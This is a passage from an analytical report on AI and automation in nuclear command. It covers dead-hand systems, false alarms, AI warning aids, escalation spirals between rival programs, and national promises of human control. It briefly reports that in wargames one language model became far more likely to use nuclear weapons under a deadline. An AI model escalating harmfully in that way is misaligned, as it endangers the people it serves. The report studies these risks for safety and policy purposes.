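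They noted that their system would differ from Perimeter because it would act on "its own assessment of the inbound threat". Perimeter waits for a nuclear explosion, so a false alarm alone would not trigger it. The proposed American system could launch in response to tracks on a screen, before any weapon had exploded. The best argument for Perimeter, that it lets leaders wait, therefore does not support this proposal, which is meant to speed up the response.

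O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, disputed the premise a few weeks later. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary missile over a long flight, so it would give the president more time, even though its target would be harder to predict. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo can threaten ports but not Strategic Command's headquarters, which is inland in Nebraska. Submarines firing cruise missiles at Washington are a real danger, but the United States has lived with that danger for decades. O'Brien seems right that the most exotic weapons do not shorten the warning time, but a short-range attack from the sea still could, as Blair's timetable for submarine missiles shows.

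O'Brien also doubted that a program could correctly assess what was happening. Before a war, an enemy would try to feed American sensors false data, and once fighting began, it would attack the satellites and communication links. A Go program is always given the position of every piece, but a retaliation program would have to determine whether a satellite had stopped transmitting because of a nuclear attack, a conventional attack or a fault. Designing it to ignore such losses might make it miss a nuclear attack, while designing it to react to them could lead it to start a nuclear war after a communication failure.

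Michael Horowitz, the political scientist who studied automation bias, gave Field two further objections. Developers would have to train the warning software entirely on simulated attacks, and the United States does not need an automated system's speed because it can retaliate after absorbing a strike. The country always has missile submarines at sea, and they could still fire if an enemy destroyed every silo.

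Lowther and McGiffin reply that a second strike means there has already been a first one. That is true, but an automated launch would not stop missiles already in flight. It could save American lives only by deterring the attack, which the submarines also do. A better reply is that a submarine needs an order, and the people who give orders might be dead. O'Brien's solution is a letter of last resort, sealed instructions that a submarine commander opens if the government has gone. Other options include mobile command posts and aerial refuelling to keep the president's plane in the air for longer. None of these requires a machine to decide whether an attack has happened.

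Schwartz and Horowitz also object that automated nuclear retaliation could not be undone. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped out about a trillion dollars of market value within minutes, and the market then recovered, but no similar recovery could restore a destroyed city.

### Giving up control to win a crisis

Perimeter and the American proposal were both meant to retaliate for a nuclear attack. A government could also automate a threat to get something it wants, and in that case losing control would be an advantage.

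A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe when the target can retaliate, because carrying it out would be suicidal. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such crises to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window will probably win, since only the other driver can still avoid the crash. Political scientists call this kind of commitment tying one's hands. An automated launch system is an extreme example, because the computer would launch even if doing so were suicidal, unless somebody had programmed it to take that into account.

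Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea on the British public and members of parliament. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded NATO member Estonia. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision. In the other, AI will carry out the threat automatically if Russia's warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft, and British and American intelligence confirm that the system is on.

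The first experiment, in September 2023, involved 800 members of the public. The second, in February 2024, involved about 1,060 and used milder wording, which left out the statement that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. In October 2024, 117 members of parliament answered questions about both versions, in random order.

| Effect of automating the threat | Public, first experiment | Public, second experiment | Members of parliament |
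|---|---|---|---|
| Russia seems likelier to carry it out | Yes, by 12.3 points | Yes | No, about 39% either way |
| Less support for defying it | Yes | No clear effect | Yes, by about 9 points |
| An accidental launch seems likelier | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | No clear effect |

In the first experiment, the share of people who strongly opposed defying the threat rose from 10.9 to 20 per cent, but between 42 and 47 per cent still supported using force in both versions. The automated threat did not make people feel more threatened by Russia or more willing to spend money on defence, although Schwartz and Horowitz had expected it to do both, to Russia's disadvantage. They think these attitudes were already too strong for the type of threat to change them much.

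The results do not quite fit the theory, which predicts that automation makes people back down because they find the threat more believable. The members of parliament became more willing to back down, but they did not find the threat any more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have thought a retreat would be easier to justify to voters. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations. The members also saw both versions, so some may have answered differently because they thought the comparison called for different answers, although earlier research suggests that this is a smaller problem than it sounds.

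The scenario also removed the largest practical obstacle, convincing rivals that the system is real, by having intelligence agencies confirm that it was on. In a follow-up article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) acknowledge that a real government could hardly show the source code to its rivals, who might find a weakness in it. It would also have a reason to bluff, since a fake system would bring the same advantage without the danger. They argue that a threatened country might back down even if it only suspected that the system was real, but they did not test this. They call the effects meaningful but modest, which seems fair.

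### The same reluctance stops both kinds of launch

An automated threat is both more believable and more dangerous than a human one because a machine is more likely to carry it out. Suppose NATO thinks that, if it crossed the line, there is a 10 per cent chance that Putin would carry out the threat and a 95 per cent chance that a machine would. Suppose also that there is a 5 per cent chance that Russian sensors will report a NATO attack that has not happened at some point during the crisis.

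If Putin is just as reluctant to launch after a false report as after a true one, the chance of a mistaken launch is 0.5 per cent under human control (0.05 × 0.1) and 4.75 per cent under the machine (0.05 × 0.95). Automation therefore makes both the threat's believability and the chance of a mistaken launch nine and a half times as high. The real difference in the chance of a mistaken launch would probably be larger, because a person might also notice that the report was false.

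A way to cancel the launch would reduce the danger, but it would also make the threat of retaliation less credible. If Putin could cancel the launch, NATO might doubt that he would let it go ahead, and automation was meant to remove that doubt. A government could hide the override and claim that none existed, but it would then face the usual difficulties of bluffing.

The risk of an accident also depends on what triggers the system. Perimeter looks for nuclear explosions, which are rare and hard to mistake. The system in the Estonian scenario would look for missile launches and strike aircraft, and air forces near a war zone fly strike aircraft routinely. NATO could obey the threat and still trigger the system with a routine patrol. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident might encourage the threatened country to back down, but accepting the red line would not end the danger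 while the system remained on.

### Players who chose to automate

Some people choose automation in a simulated crisis without anyone suggesting it. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. Most players were senior professionals, though only about 16 per cent claimed nuclear expertise.

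The researchers told some teams that the neighbour had found a way to hack their nuclear command system and could probably cut off their ability to launch. They told other teams that they could do the same to the neighbour, and told the rest both things or neither. Each team wrote a plan for a limited crisis and then one for an invasion in which the neighbour was considering a nuclear first strike.

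The games gave little support to the common theory that leaders who fear losing command will launch while they still can. No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis, and only 9 per cent did in the second. The teams that did could all hack the neighbour. Teams that were vulnerable but could not hack the neighbour never launched, and many of their players said the vulnerability had made them more cautious.

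But some of the vulnerable teams looked for ways to retaliate without their command system. One planned to "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces". Another wanted to bring its nuclear command "to an autonomous level". A third would have announced that every nuclear site had automatic authority to retaliate if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war. One team instead gave the decision to lower-level commanders and told them to retaliate with nuclear weapons even if the only attack was a successful hack of the command system, so a hack that killed nobody could have started a nuclear war.

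These plans show that the idea occurs to people under pressure and can look like a precaution, but not how often a real cabinet would choose it. Schneider and colleagues report that many teams turned to delegation or automation, but give no separate count for automation. The players also risked nothing by writing "dead hand" in a plan, and no opponent responded to it.

Automation is also an odd defence against a hacker who could cut communications, because a system like Perimeter treats lost communications as a sign that the leaders are dead. The hacker would have met one of the system's conditions for retaliating, though it would still need evidence of an explosion.

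### What errors do when nobody checks them

Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers?* describes three main routes to an inadvertent war between Russia and the United States: a false alarm from early warning, Perimeter (Russia's "Dead Hand" system) wrongly indicating an attack, and a conventional war that escalates. The first two can combine, because a false warning might persuade the General Staff to switch Perimeter on.

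Russia may also have fewer people who could stop such a warning than it once planned. Ryabikhin writes that the designers of the Oko satellites intended to include a visual channel so that operators could judge the situation for themselves, but later removed it. They argued that experts had written and tested the algorithm, while an operator had less training and was subject to emotion. In 1983, operators watching the satellite's pictures saw no missiles, which was one reason to doubt the alarm. An operator can still argue that a warning is mistaken, but the system raises the threat level automatically.

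Once Perimeter is on, a malfunction would have to affect several parts at once. Suppose that, during a crisis, the sensors have a one in 1,000 chance of falsely reporting a nuclear explosion, and that the link to the leaders has a one in 100 chance of being down at the time. If the two faults are unrelated, both will occur once in 100,000 such crises. If a tenth of the false reports come from events that also cut the link, the figure is about one in 9,000. (All these numbers are invented, since the real ones are secret.)

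A heavy conventional strike on a command bunker could be such an event. It would shake the ground, raise the air pressure and break the cables. The radiation readings should then contradict those from the other sensors, unless the strike had also damaged a reactor or a weapons store. If the system launched after that, it would be a design failure rather than a malfunction, because the system would have correctly applied its rules to a situation its designers had not allowed for. A terrorist bomb, or an accident with one of Russia's own warheads, would be even harder for the system to handle, because the sensors would correctly detect the explosion but could not identify who had caused it.

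The system that Lowther and McGiffin proposed would be more exposed to false warnings, since it would not wait for an explosion. A program could handle some malfunctions well. In June 1980 officers rejected the faulty chip's figures partly because the sensors had detected nothing, and a programmer could write that comparison into the software. Errors would be harder to catch when the sensors agree, as when a badly trained classifier reports a volley of unarmed test missiles as an attack. Officers might still be arguing when the tracks turned towards empty ocean, but a system built to beat a six-minute deadline might have launched by then.

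Automated retaliation would also turn wrong advice directly into action. Normally a president can reject a recommendation that does not suit the circumstances, but under this proposal the president would already have approved a response to a category of attack, perhaps years earlier. For example, the approved response to a few Russian missiles might be a strike on Russian bases. If a mutinous Russian submarine crew fired two missiles and the Russian president telephoned to say so, a person would at least want to hear the call before deciding. The program would launch the strike anyway, unless its categories included an exception for a mutiny.

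The barriers against an unintended order would also be weaker. Launch codes stop a faulty machine from sending a valid order only if the machine does not have them. Perimeter's activation message gives the radio station the codes it needs, so an order the station sent by mistake would be valid. The missiles would then fire without their crews, which removes the two-person check at the end of the chain. The order could also be difficult to cancel, because if a broken link had led the system to treat living leaders as dead, they might have no way to correct it.

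The decision would then fall to the people in Perimeter's bunker, if they have a choice at all. With their communication line dead, they would have nobody to ask and no other source to check the system's readings against. Thompson (2009) asked Yarynich what he would do as a soldier with a checklist and every reason to believe that his country was gone. Yarynich replied, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

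## Whether AI advice would make nuclear crises safer

Most officials who want AI in nuclear command want it to inform people, not to launch missiles. Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear arms control at the US State Department, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that a blanket rule of "no AI in NC3" would be "profoundly wrong". McGuire expects AI to be hugely useful for early warning, but would let only the president decide to start using nuclear weapons. Shanahan accepts that AI could improve warning, but thinks the risks of much faster decisions, or of less human involvement in them, probably outweigh the benefits. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* quotes that judgement while arguing for a limited role. The disagreement is over whether a government can get better information without deciding faster.

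### What software could do better than people

Michael Horowitz, the political scientist who studied automation bias and was a Pentagon official from 2022 to 2024, sets out the case that AI could help in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). Software that recognised a launch sooner could "buy back time" for a president to think, easing the pressure to answer a false warning with a hasty strike. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at the National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that even a few minutes would matter a lot. A president with more time and information might choose to ride out the attack.

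Software also doesn't get tired. The alarms of 3 June 1980 and September 1983 both came in the middle of the night, when people are less alert. Stress can make people misread correct data. In July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Hays cites the case as a warning about decisions made too fast for deliberation. The Navy's investigation found that crew members had reported the aircraft descending, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing.

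AI's lack of fear is a more doubtful advantage. Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, attributes Petrov's decision partly to a fear of being personally to blame for a nuclear war, which gave him a reason to look for another explanation. A program has no such fear, and in Payne's games a deadline was enough to make one language model far more likely to use nuclear weapons.

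Rejecting good software would also do harm. Horowitz expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and finally about as much as it deserves. Union generals in the American Civil War showed too little trust when they preferred muzzle-loading guns even though better rifles were already reliable. Officers with too little trust in a program might ignore it when it had correctly identified a false alarm. But Horowitz adds that a little excess doubt could be useful in missile warning, to guard against automation bias.

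Agahi thinks AI could also improve how warning systems verify and present information. But presentation is hard to get right, because a president might react quite differently to two alerts describing the same satellite picture. The Federation of American Scientists gives the example of a green box that reads "missile fueling identified" and a flashing red one that reads "missile launch preparation detected".

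### A program that looks for false alarms

Sankaran doubts that AI would add much speed, because the American warning system already processes satellite and radar data very quickly. The physicist Richard Garwin complained that a leader's role in that system is "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors". Sankaran would instead use AI to look for evidence that no attack is happening, and to show it to frightened people who have just been told that one is.

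Sankaran suggests training the program on past false alarms. Only about half a dozen serious ones are well documented, and they had different causes. Military archives should contain many more minor ones, since NORAD held as many as 255 low-level conferences in a year. But a program trained on those would mostly learn to dismiss alarms that had not convinced anyone.

Information from outside the sensors would probably help more. The positions of the sun and the satellite could have raised doubts in 1983, as could a timetable of software tests in November 1979 and Norway's launch notice in 1995. Programmers could write these checks without machine learning, as rules that officers could inspect. Machine learning would be most valuable for causes of false alarms that nobody had thought to list, but developers have no examples of those.

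A good program of this kind could still be very useful. The illustrative detector described earlier gives an average of 0.99 true alarms and 5.26 false ones a century, so about 16 per cent of its alarms are real. Suppose that Sankaran's program finds an innocent explanation for 95 per cent of the false alarms and, wrongly, for 5 per cent of the real attacks. The chance of an attack then falls to about 1 per cent (0.05 ÷ 5.05) when the program finds an innocent explanation, and rises to about 78 per cent (0.94 ÷ 1.20) when it doesn't.

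A program meant to encourage restraint could make a mistaken launch more likely. A president will be more inclined to launch after hearing that the program found no sign of a false alarm. But if the alarm has a new kind of cause, the program may be much less reliable than its tests suggested. If it can explain only half of such false alarms, the chance of an attack when it finds no explanation is about 26 per cent, while the officers still believe it is 78 per cent.

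The program would also classify one real attack in 20 as a false alarm. The United States might then lose silo missiles that it could have launched, but the first explosions would reveal the mistake and its submarines could still retaliate. A country with a few missiles at known bases might lose them all, so it would want the program to classify an alarm as false only when a real attack was extremely unlikely.

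Somebody would have to choose that level of certainty, and the choice can greatly change the results. *Bad Idea*, a commentary from CSIS, the think tank where Jensen works, describes a test in which Amazon's face-recognition software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots. Amazon replied that the testers had used the default confidence threshold of 80 per cent instead of the 95 per cent it suggested for police work. *Bad Idea* asks what threshold would be acceptable for nuclear decisions. As with the alarm itself, the answer depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

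An enemy who knew how the program worked could try to make an attack look like a false alarm, for example by firing a few missiles when sunlight was dazzling the satellites. Petrov's reasoning about five missiles had the same weakness. The attack would have to be small to pass as a false alarm, so it could not destroy hundreds of silos, but it might still kill a country's leaders.

### Where the saved minutes would go

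Even instant analysis would save little time. In Blair's timetable, the warning crews take about three minutes, so removing that step would give the president ten minutes to decide instead of seven. Software also couldn't speed up radar detection, because a radar can't detect a missile until it rises above the radar's horizon.

The president might not get those three minutes either. Participants in the federation's workshop worried that AI could leave leaders with less time, because quick analysis encourages quick decisions and speeds up a conflict. Official statements give some grounds for this worry. Strategic Command told Congress in 2025 that it would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", and Trevithick reports that Air Force and Space Force officials hope it will speed up decision cycles. Strategic Command and these officials may mean only the staff work that comes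 before a decision, but neither promises a president more time to think.

The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* goes further, claiming that all nine nuclear-armed states are deploying systems designed specifically to shorten the time between detection and decision. The claim is hard to accept as it stands because so little is public about several of those states.

The time AI saves could be lost without anyone deciding to give it up. The crews Blair describes lost their jobs for taking eight minutes to assess an alarm, and if software gave an answer in ten seconds, even three minutes might look slow. A rival that expected faster American decisions might also shorten its own procedures for fear of being caught unprepared. Hays warns that automation could move so fast that it bypasses the sensors needed to confirm a first report. He also notes that engineers designed the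 electronic locks on American weapons to slow the process and give people a last chance to intervene.

Three minutes is also far less time than some good decisions have needed. Singer notes that many of the most dangerous American proposals in the Cuban missile crisis came in the first days, and that officials later rejected them. No improvement in data processing would give leaders days to decide.

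A government can gain time without AI. The federation recommends comparing AI with changes of doctrine, reorganisation and simpler upgrades before adopting it, but participants in its workshop knew of no American guidance for doing so. In Blair's timetable, officers take about five minutes to reach the president. If better communications and more practice cut this to one minute, they would gain about four minutes, more than perfect analysis could. Deciding in advance to ride out an attack would remove the launch deadline, but the country would lose its silo missiles if the attack were real.

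AI would be more useful after such a change, because a president who did not have to launch within minutes could let officers check its output. The workshop's speakers were less worried about AI output that people could check without time pressure. The extra minutes are most useful with launch under attack, but officers then also have the least chance of catching a program's mistake.

### When each side's program reacts to the other's

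Faster analysis is riskier when both sides in a crisis have it. Suppose two rivals each use a program to estimate the chance that the other will attack. Both programs have learned from old records that any military precaution is three times as likely before an attack as at other times. Both start with an estimate of 1 per cent and recommend a further precaution whenever the estimate rises.

In this example, one country cancels military leave because of a rumour. A second country's AI program detects the cancellation, raises its estimate of the risk of attack and recommends cancelling leave too. When the second country does so, the first country's program detects it, and the exchange continues. The table shows what each program reports if both governments follow the advice.

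| Latest precaution by the rival | Estimated chance of attack |
|---|---|
| Cancels military leave | 3% |
| Disperses its bombers | 8% |
| Sends more submarines to sea | 21% |
| Moves mobile missiles out of their garrisons | 45% |
| Moves its leaders to bunkers | 71% |

Neither country plans to attack, every sensor is accurate, and both programs calculate correctly. But each program wrongly treats the rival's replies to its own side's moves as new evidence of hostile intent. If the later precautions were only replies, they were almost no evidence of hostile intent, and the estimates should have stayed near 3 per cent. Both programs have this design flaw, but an engineer who inspected only one of them might find nothing wrong with it.

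People can get into the same spiral, but they can also choose not to escalate. When Soviet forces went on alert during Able Archer in 1983, Leonard Perroots, an American general, advised against raising American readiness in response. A program following the rule above would have recommended a precaution.

Whether such a spiral stops depends on how strongly each side responds. If each responds to an increase in the other's readiness with one 80 per cent as large, the steps shrink and the crisis settles, with the first country's total increase about 2.8 times its original one. If each responds with an increase 110 per cent as large, the steps grow by 21 per cent with every round of one response from each side. After ten rounds, they are nearly seven times their original size.

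The two countries' responses multiply, so caution on one side may not be enough. If one country answers each step with one 60 per cent as large, but the other answers with one twice as large, the steps still grow by 20 per cent each round (0.6 × 2 = 1.2). A government that tests only its own program therefore can't show that a crisis would settle.

The faster governments reply to each other, the less time people have to notice that something is going wrong. Ten exchanges in which each government replies once would take five days if each reply took six hours, but only five hours if each took 15 minutes.

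American financial regulators described a loop of this kind in automated trading in their 2010 report on the "flash crash" of 6 May that year. An investment fund's program was selling contracts worth about $4.1 billion at a rate tied to trading volume, whatever the price. Other firms' programs bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. Its rule was based on the assumption that heavy trading meant plenty of willing buyers. Researchers have since disputed how much of the crash the program caused.

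The flash crash differs from a nuclear crisis in several ways. Trading programs place their own orders within milliseconds, whereas military advice has to pass through people, and bombers and submarines take hours to move, so leaders have time to telephone each other. Other differences make the nuclear case worse. Governments hide much of what their forces are doing, while traders can all see the same prices. Falling prices eventually attract buyers, but a rival raising its alert level gives a frightened government little reason to relax. Prices also began to recover after the exchange stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds, and no outside body could make two armed forces pause. The flash crash is therefore good evidence that programs can drive one another to extremes without a malfunction, but poor evidence that a nuclear crisis would get out of control in minutes.

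### Confidence in retaliation

Horowitz thinks the risk a state will accept from AI depends mainly on its second-strike capability, meaning its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A state that is sure it could retaliate gains little from faster or more automatic responses and still risks their errors. Speed matters more to a state that expects to lose its weapons or leaders in the first minutes of an attack, so it might accept unreliable software to respond faster. Horowitz thinks North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, would be more tempted to do this than the United States.

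Horowitz also expects autocracies to take more risks, because their leaders often distrust their own soldiers and may prefer machines that obey. This explanation is hard to separate from the second-strike argument. The Soviet Union built Perimeter although it had thousands of warheads, many of them at sea. That fits the second-strike argument only if confidence in being able to strike back includes confidence that the leaders who give the order will survive. McGuire's explanation is that Moscow did not trust its people to carry out a launch. North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces calls for a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system. The law fits both explanations, and it doesn't specify whether a machine or an officer would launch the strike.

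The argument seems right about incentives, but it would be easier to test if Horowitz had defined in advance which uses of AI count as dangerous. The United States has one of the world's most secure second-strike forces, and its commanders are the most open about wanting AI in nuclear command. Horowitz can reply that they want the safer kinds, but without a definition, almost any American program could be counted as safe. Horowitz acknowledges that there is not yet enough evidence to settle the matter.

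AI could also weaken the confidence the argument depends on. McGuire is "profoundly worried" that better detection will expose missile submarines, and wouldn't bet on them staying hidden for even the next five to ten years. Vaddi doesn't think this is close. Horowitz is sceptical too, because tracking submarines would take a huge number of sensors, better batteries and better underwater communications. Mobile missiles would have time to move before a strike reached them.

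The sceptics have the stronger technical argument for now. But a government might react to the fear of detection long before anyone could reliably find its submarines. Vaddi suggests that even a 10 per cent increase in the risk might change how the United States deploys its nuclear forces. Some experts at the federation's workshop thought that China was enlarging its arsenal because it feared for the survival of its weapons. Better surveillance by one country could therefore push a rival to automate hastily, as Horowitz expects insecure states to do.

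### Are people the real danger?

Singer argues that AI will not start a nuclear war but is making it more likely that people will. No leader, elected or not, would hand AI the most important decision of a lifetime, and only 3 per cent of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time". He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. He writes that armed forces want AI to find moving targets in conventional war, whereas nuclear weapons are for large targets that planners have usually chosen beforehand.

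This argument is persuasive about launch decisions, but less so about planning and advice. The Chinese requests were public, and a secret nuclear project would probably not appear among them. Nuclear planners also have to plan for targets that move. Vaddi gives the example of a mobile missile launcher in a forest, which might take two or three nuclear weapons to destroy if the information about its location is out of date. According to the CSIS commentary, an American research project was already exploring AI for targeting Soviet missile launchers in the late 1980s.

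Singer also says that leaders would not follow a machine's advice against their own judgement. That is probably true when they know the advice came from a machine, but the officers who prepared to board the Chinese ship apparently didn't know that AI had helped to write the report they were acting on. NTI (2025), which interviewed 32 experts, warns that having a human in the loop may be necessary but not sufficient, because AI can make the information people rely on less reliable.

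Singer thinks the danger comes from arms races, misperception and faster weapons. China has deterred the United States with about 600 warheads to America's 3,700, but leaders may believe that coming second in AI means losing everything. Singer says hypersonic glide weapons could cut a leader's decision time to single-digit minutes because they get much closer before sensors detect them. But an infrared satellite should still detect the rocket that launches one. The weapon would mainly reduce the time for radar tracking, which is the second check against false alarms.

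Shanahan replies to the sceptics that a nuclear decision draws on far more than the nuclear command system. Conventional weapons, intelligence sensors and ordinary office software all shape what leaders believe, so an error in any of them could affect the decision. An enemy could add to the confusion with a faked recording of a general or a head of government. Singer also worries about deception, so the two disagree mainly about where to look for the danger. Singer would give priority to limiting hypersonic weapons, while Shanahan wants governments to examine every system that might influence a nuclear decision.

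Such an error is most likely to start in a conventional war. Horowitz notes that a government afraid of losing a fast, AI-driven war might adopt launch on warning or give commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons. He also gives the counter-argument that war plans already account for sudden conventional defeat. That is less reassuring where conventional and nuclear forces share command systems.

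For example, a targeting program might correctly identify a radar as part of a rival's air defences and recommend destroying it. If the same radar also watches for nuclear missiles, the rival loses part of its warning system in the middle of a war. Its officers may treat the loss as the first step of a nuclear attack, as NORAD was prepared to do in a crisis. Vaddi suggests that conventional weapons already circling overhead could destroy the mobile launcher, which would save a nuclear warhead. But the launcher's owner would see its nuclear missiles disappearing one by one and might fire the rest while it could. A rule that kept AI out of nuclear command would not apply to the software in either case.

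## Rules and engineering safeguards

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form that people will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. None of these promises bars AI from the rest of nuclear command, and outsiders have no reliable way to check whether a government is keeping its promise. Most of the protection against a false warning or bad advice would therefore have to come from how each state builds, tests and uses its own systems.

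### What the seven promises cover

The table shows the most recent position listed for each state in the Arms Control Association's fact sheet *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026. The fact sheet lists no position for Israel or North Korea.

| State | Statement | What the state supports |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) conference, May 2026 | A human in the loop for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
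| Britain | Endorsement of an international declaration, 2024 | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
| France | Report to the NPT conference, 2026 | The same, by reference to a joint paper of 2022 |
| Russia | Report to the NPT conference, 2026 | A decisive role for human judgement in the field of nuclear weapons |
| China | White paper, November 2025 | Human control of all relevant weapons systems |
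| India | Statement in Geneva, February 2026 | Human control of decisions regarding nuclear weapons |
| Pakistan | Reply to a UN resolution of 2024 | Human control of decisions to use nuclear weapons |

In the best-known promise, made on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Vaddi, the former White House arms-control official, told ChinaTalk that the two governments had put the same sentence in their separate accounts of the meeting, but would not call this an agreement. The sentence covers the decision but not the warning, assessment or advice that leads to it.

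In August 2022, the United States, Britain and France made a broader joint promise to keep human control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use. Satellite warnings and staff assessments inform that decision, so the promise appears to cover them. But it doesn't specify what the person has to do. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of a human in the loop describes a weapon that can engage only targets an operator has selected and authorised. That definition is hard to apply to a classifier or a written summary. An officer who forwards a program's assessment without checking it could arguably count as the human in the loop.

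The latest American wording may also be slightly weaker. In its October 2022 nuclear policy review, the United States promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. The 2026 report leaves out those four words. Read literally, the new wording requires only that one person take part somewhere in the process, although the drafters may not have intended any change.

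The United States left the gap in the 2024 sentence at least partly on purpose. McGuire, the former State Department official, recalls that in 2021 a national commission on AI recommended limits on using AI to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but not on using it throughout nuclear command. When McGuire suggested a similar promise at the White House that year, defence officials thought it was a strange thing to say. The promise got into the 2022 review almost because they had more pressing matters to argue about.

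The promises are also vague about what happens after the first launch. Vaddi describes a possible future in which a president approves one strike option, and autonomous weapons already in the region then attack their targets without further approval. The United States has no nuclear weapons that work this way. If it built them, it could still claim that a person had decided to start the attack.

In Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress made it American policy that the use of AI "should not compromise" the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use. The automatic response that Lowther and McGiffin proposed would be hard to reconcile with this principle. But Section 1638 is only a statement of policy, and the principle concerns how people carry out an order, not how the president decides to give it.

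A government could keep all these promises, as it interprets them, and still start a war because of a false warning. AI is already used in the steps before the president's decision. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the head of Strategic Command as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it analyse large streams of data.

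### Votes and conferences

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution that Mexico proposed, goes further than most national promises by demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, not just of the decision to use nuclear weapons. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this into practice and rule out systems that start a decision on nuclear use by themselves. The preamble mentions malfunctions and misleading outputs from biased data or design as possible causes of accidental nuclear use.

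The General Assembly adopted the resolution, which does not bind states, on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, the eight states that had opposed it in committee were Argentina, Britain, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports that every nuclear-armed state opposed it or abstained, so China, India and Pakistan did not support it either.

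Four of the eight states that voted against the resolution had already endorsed human control, so a vote against it did not necessarily mean opposition to that principle. But the resolution asked states to publish how they apply the principle, which is harder than restating it. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the American delegation criticised a companion resolution on military AI as a step towards "a global governance regime". Russia has objected to putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not clearly define them.

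Russia has a point about definitions, since SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) also finds that states have no shared understanding of "human control" or "human in the loop". States can negotiate definitions, but in July 2026 the Arms Control Association knew of no active discussions among the major nuclear powers about how to apply or enforce the principle.

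The NPT review conference in April and May 2026 ended without an agreed document, largely because the United States and Iran disagreed over a passage on Iran's nuclear programme, Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*. A passage on AI in nuclear command had already been removed from the draft. According to InDepthNews, only Russia had opposed it in earlier versions. Under the final draft, states would have discussed the nuclear powers' national reports in person at the next conference, in 2031, where other governments could have asked what the human in the loop does.

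On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to a treaty banning nuclear weapons called for those weapons to remain under human control, as Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* reports. The nuclear powers did not attend the meeting.

### Why compliance is hard to check

Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't detect which program assesses a warning or how much authority it has. Two states could have the same buildings, screens and written procedures even if only one lets a program raise the alert level. The difference might be a single setting, as with the Patriot's automatic mode, and a government could change it as soon as inspectors left.

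Inspectors could in principle confirm that a program is unchanged without reading its code. The standard method is to compute a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. A state could register the hash of its warning program and let inspectors recalculate it later on the working machine. A match would show that the program was the same, but not what it did or whether a second program elsewhere did the forbidden work. To find that out, inspectors would need the code and a map of the network, which could also help their government attack the program and the network.

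Even with full access, inspectors would have to watch officers at work to learn whether they exercised real control. An officer might have a button for rejecting the program's assessment but only ten seconds to use it and a commander who expected agreement.

Because agreements are hard to verify, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) recommends that states manage the risks by imposing limits on themselves. Leaders have a selfish reason to keep a promise that humans will make the launch decision, since a machine that can launch weapons takes power away from them. However, the Soviet Perimeter system suggests that fear of an attack killing the leadership can outweigh this reason. Leaders have less reason to restrict AI in warning and advice, where it seems to make them better informed. Their promises are therefore most believable for the launch decision, which AI is least likely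 to take over.

In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) calls for a formal commitment, ideally a binding one, backed by independent audits and regular reports from military officials on how they use AI in nuclear operations. A rival could not fully verify these reports, but officials might discover that some safeguards were missing when they had to describe them in writing.

### Matching safeguards to failures

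A government can adopt engineering safeguards without waiting for a treaty, but it needs different ones for malfunctions, design failures and weak human oversight.

| Problem | Safeguard | Who would carry it out | What it would catch or prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | Redundancy | The engineers who run the system | A part that stops working or disagrees with its spare |
| Malfunction | Isolation | The same engineers | Test data or a compromised program reaching live screens |
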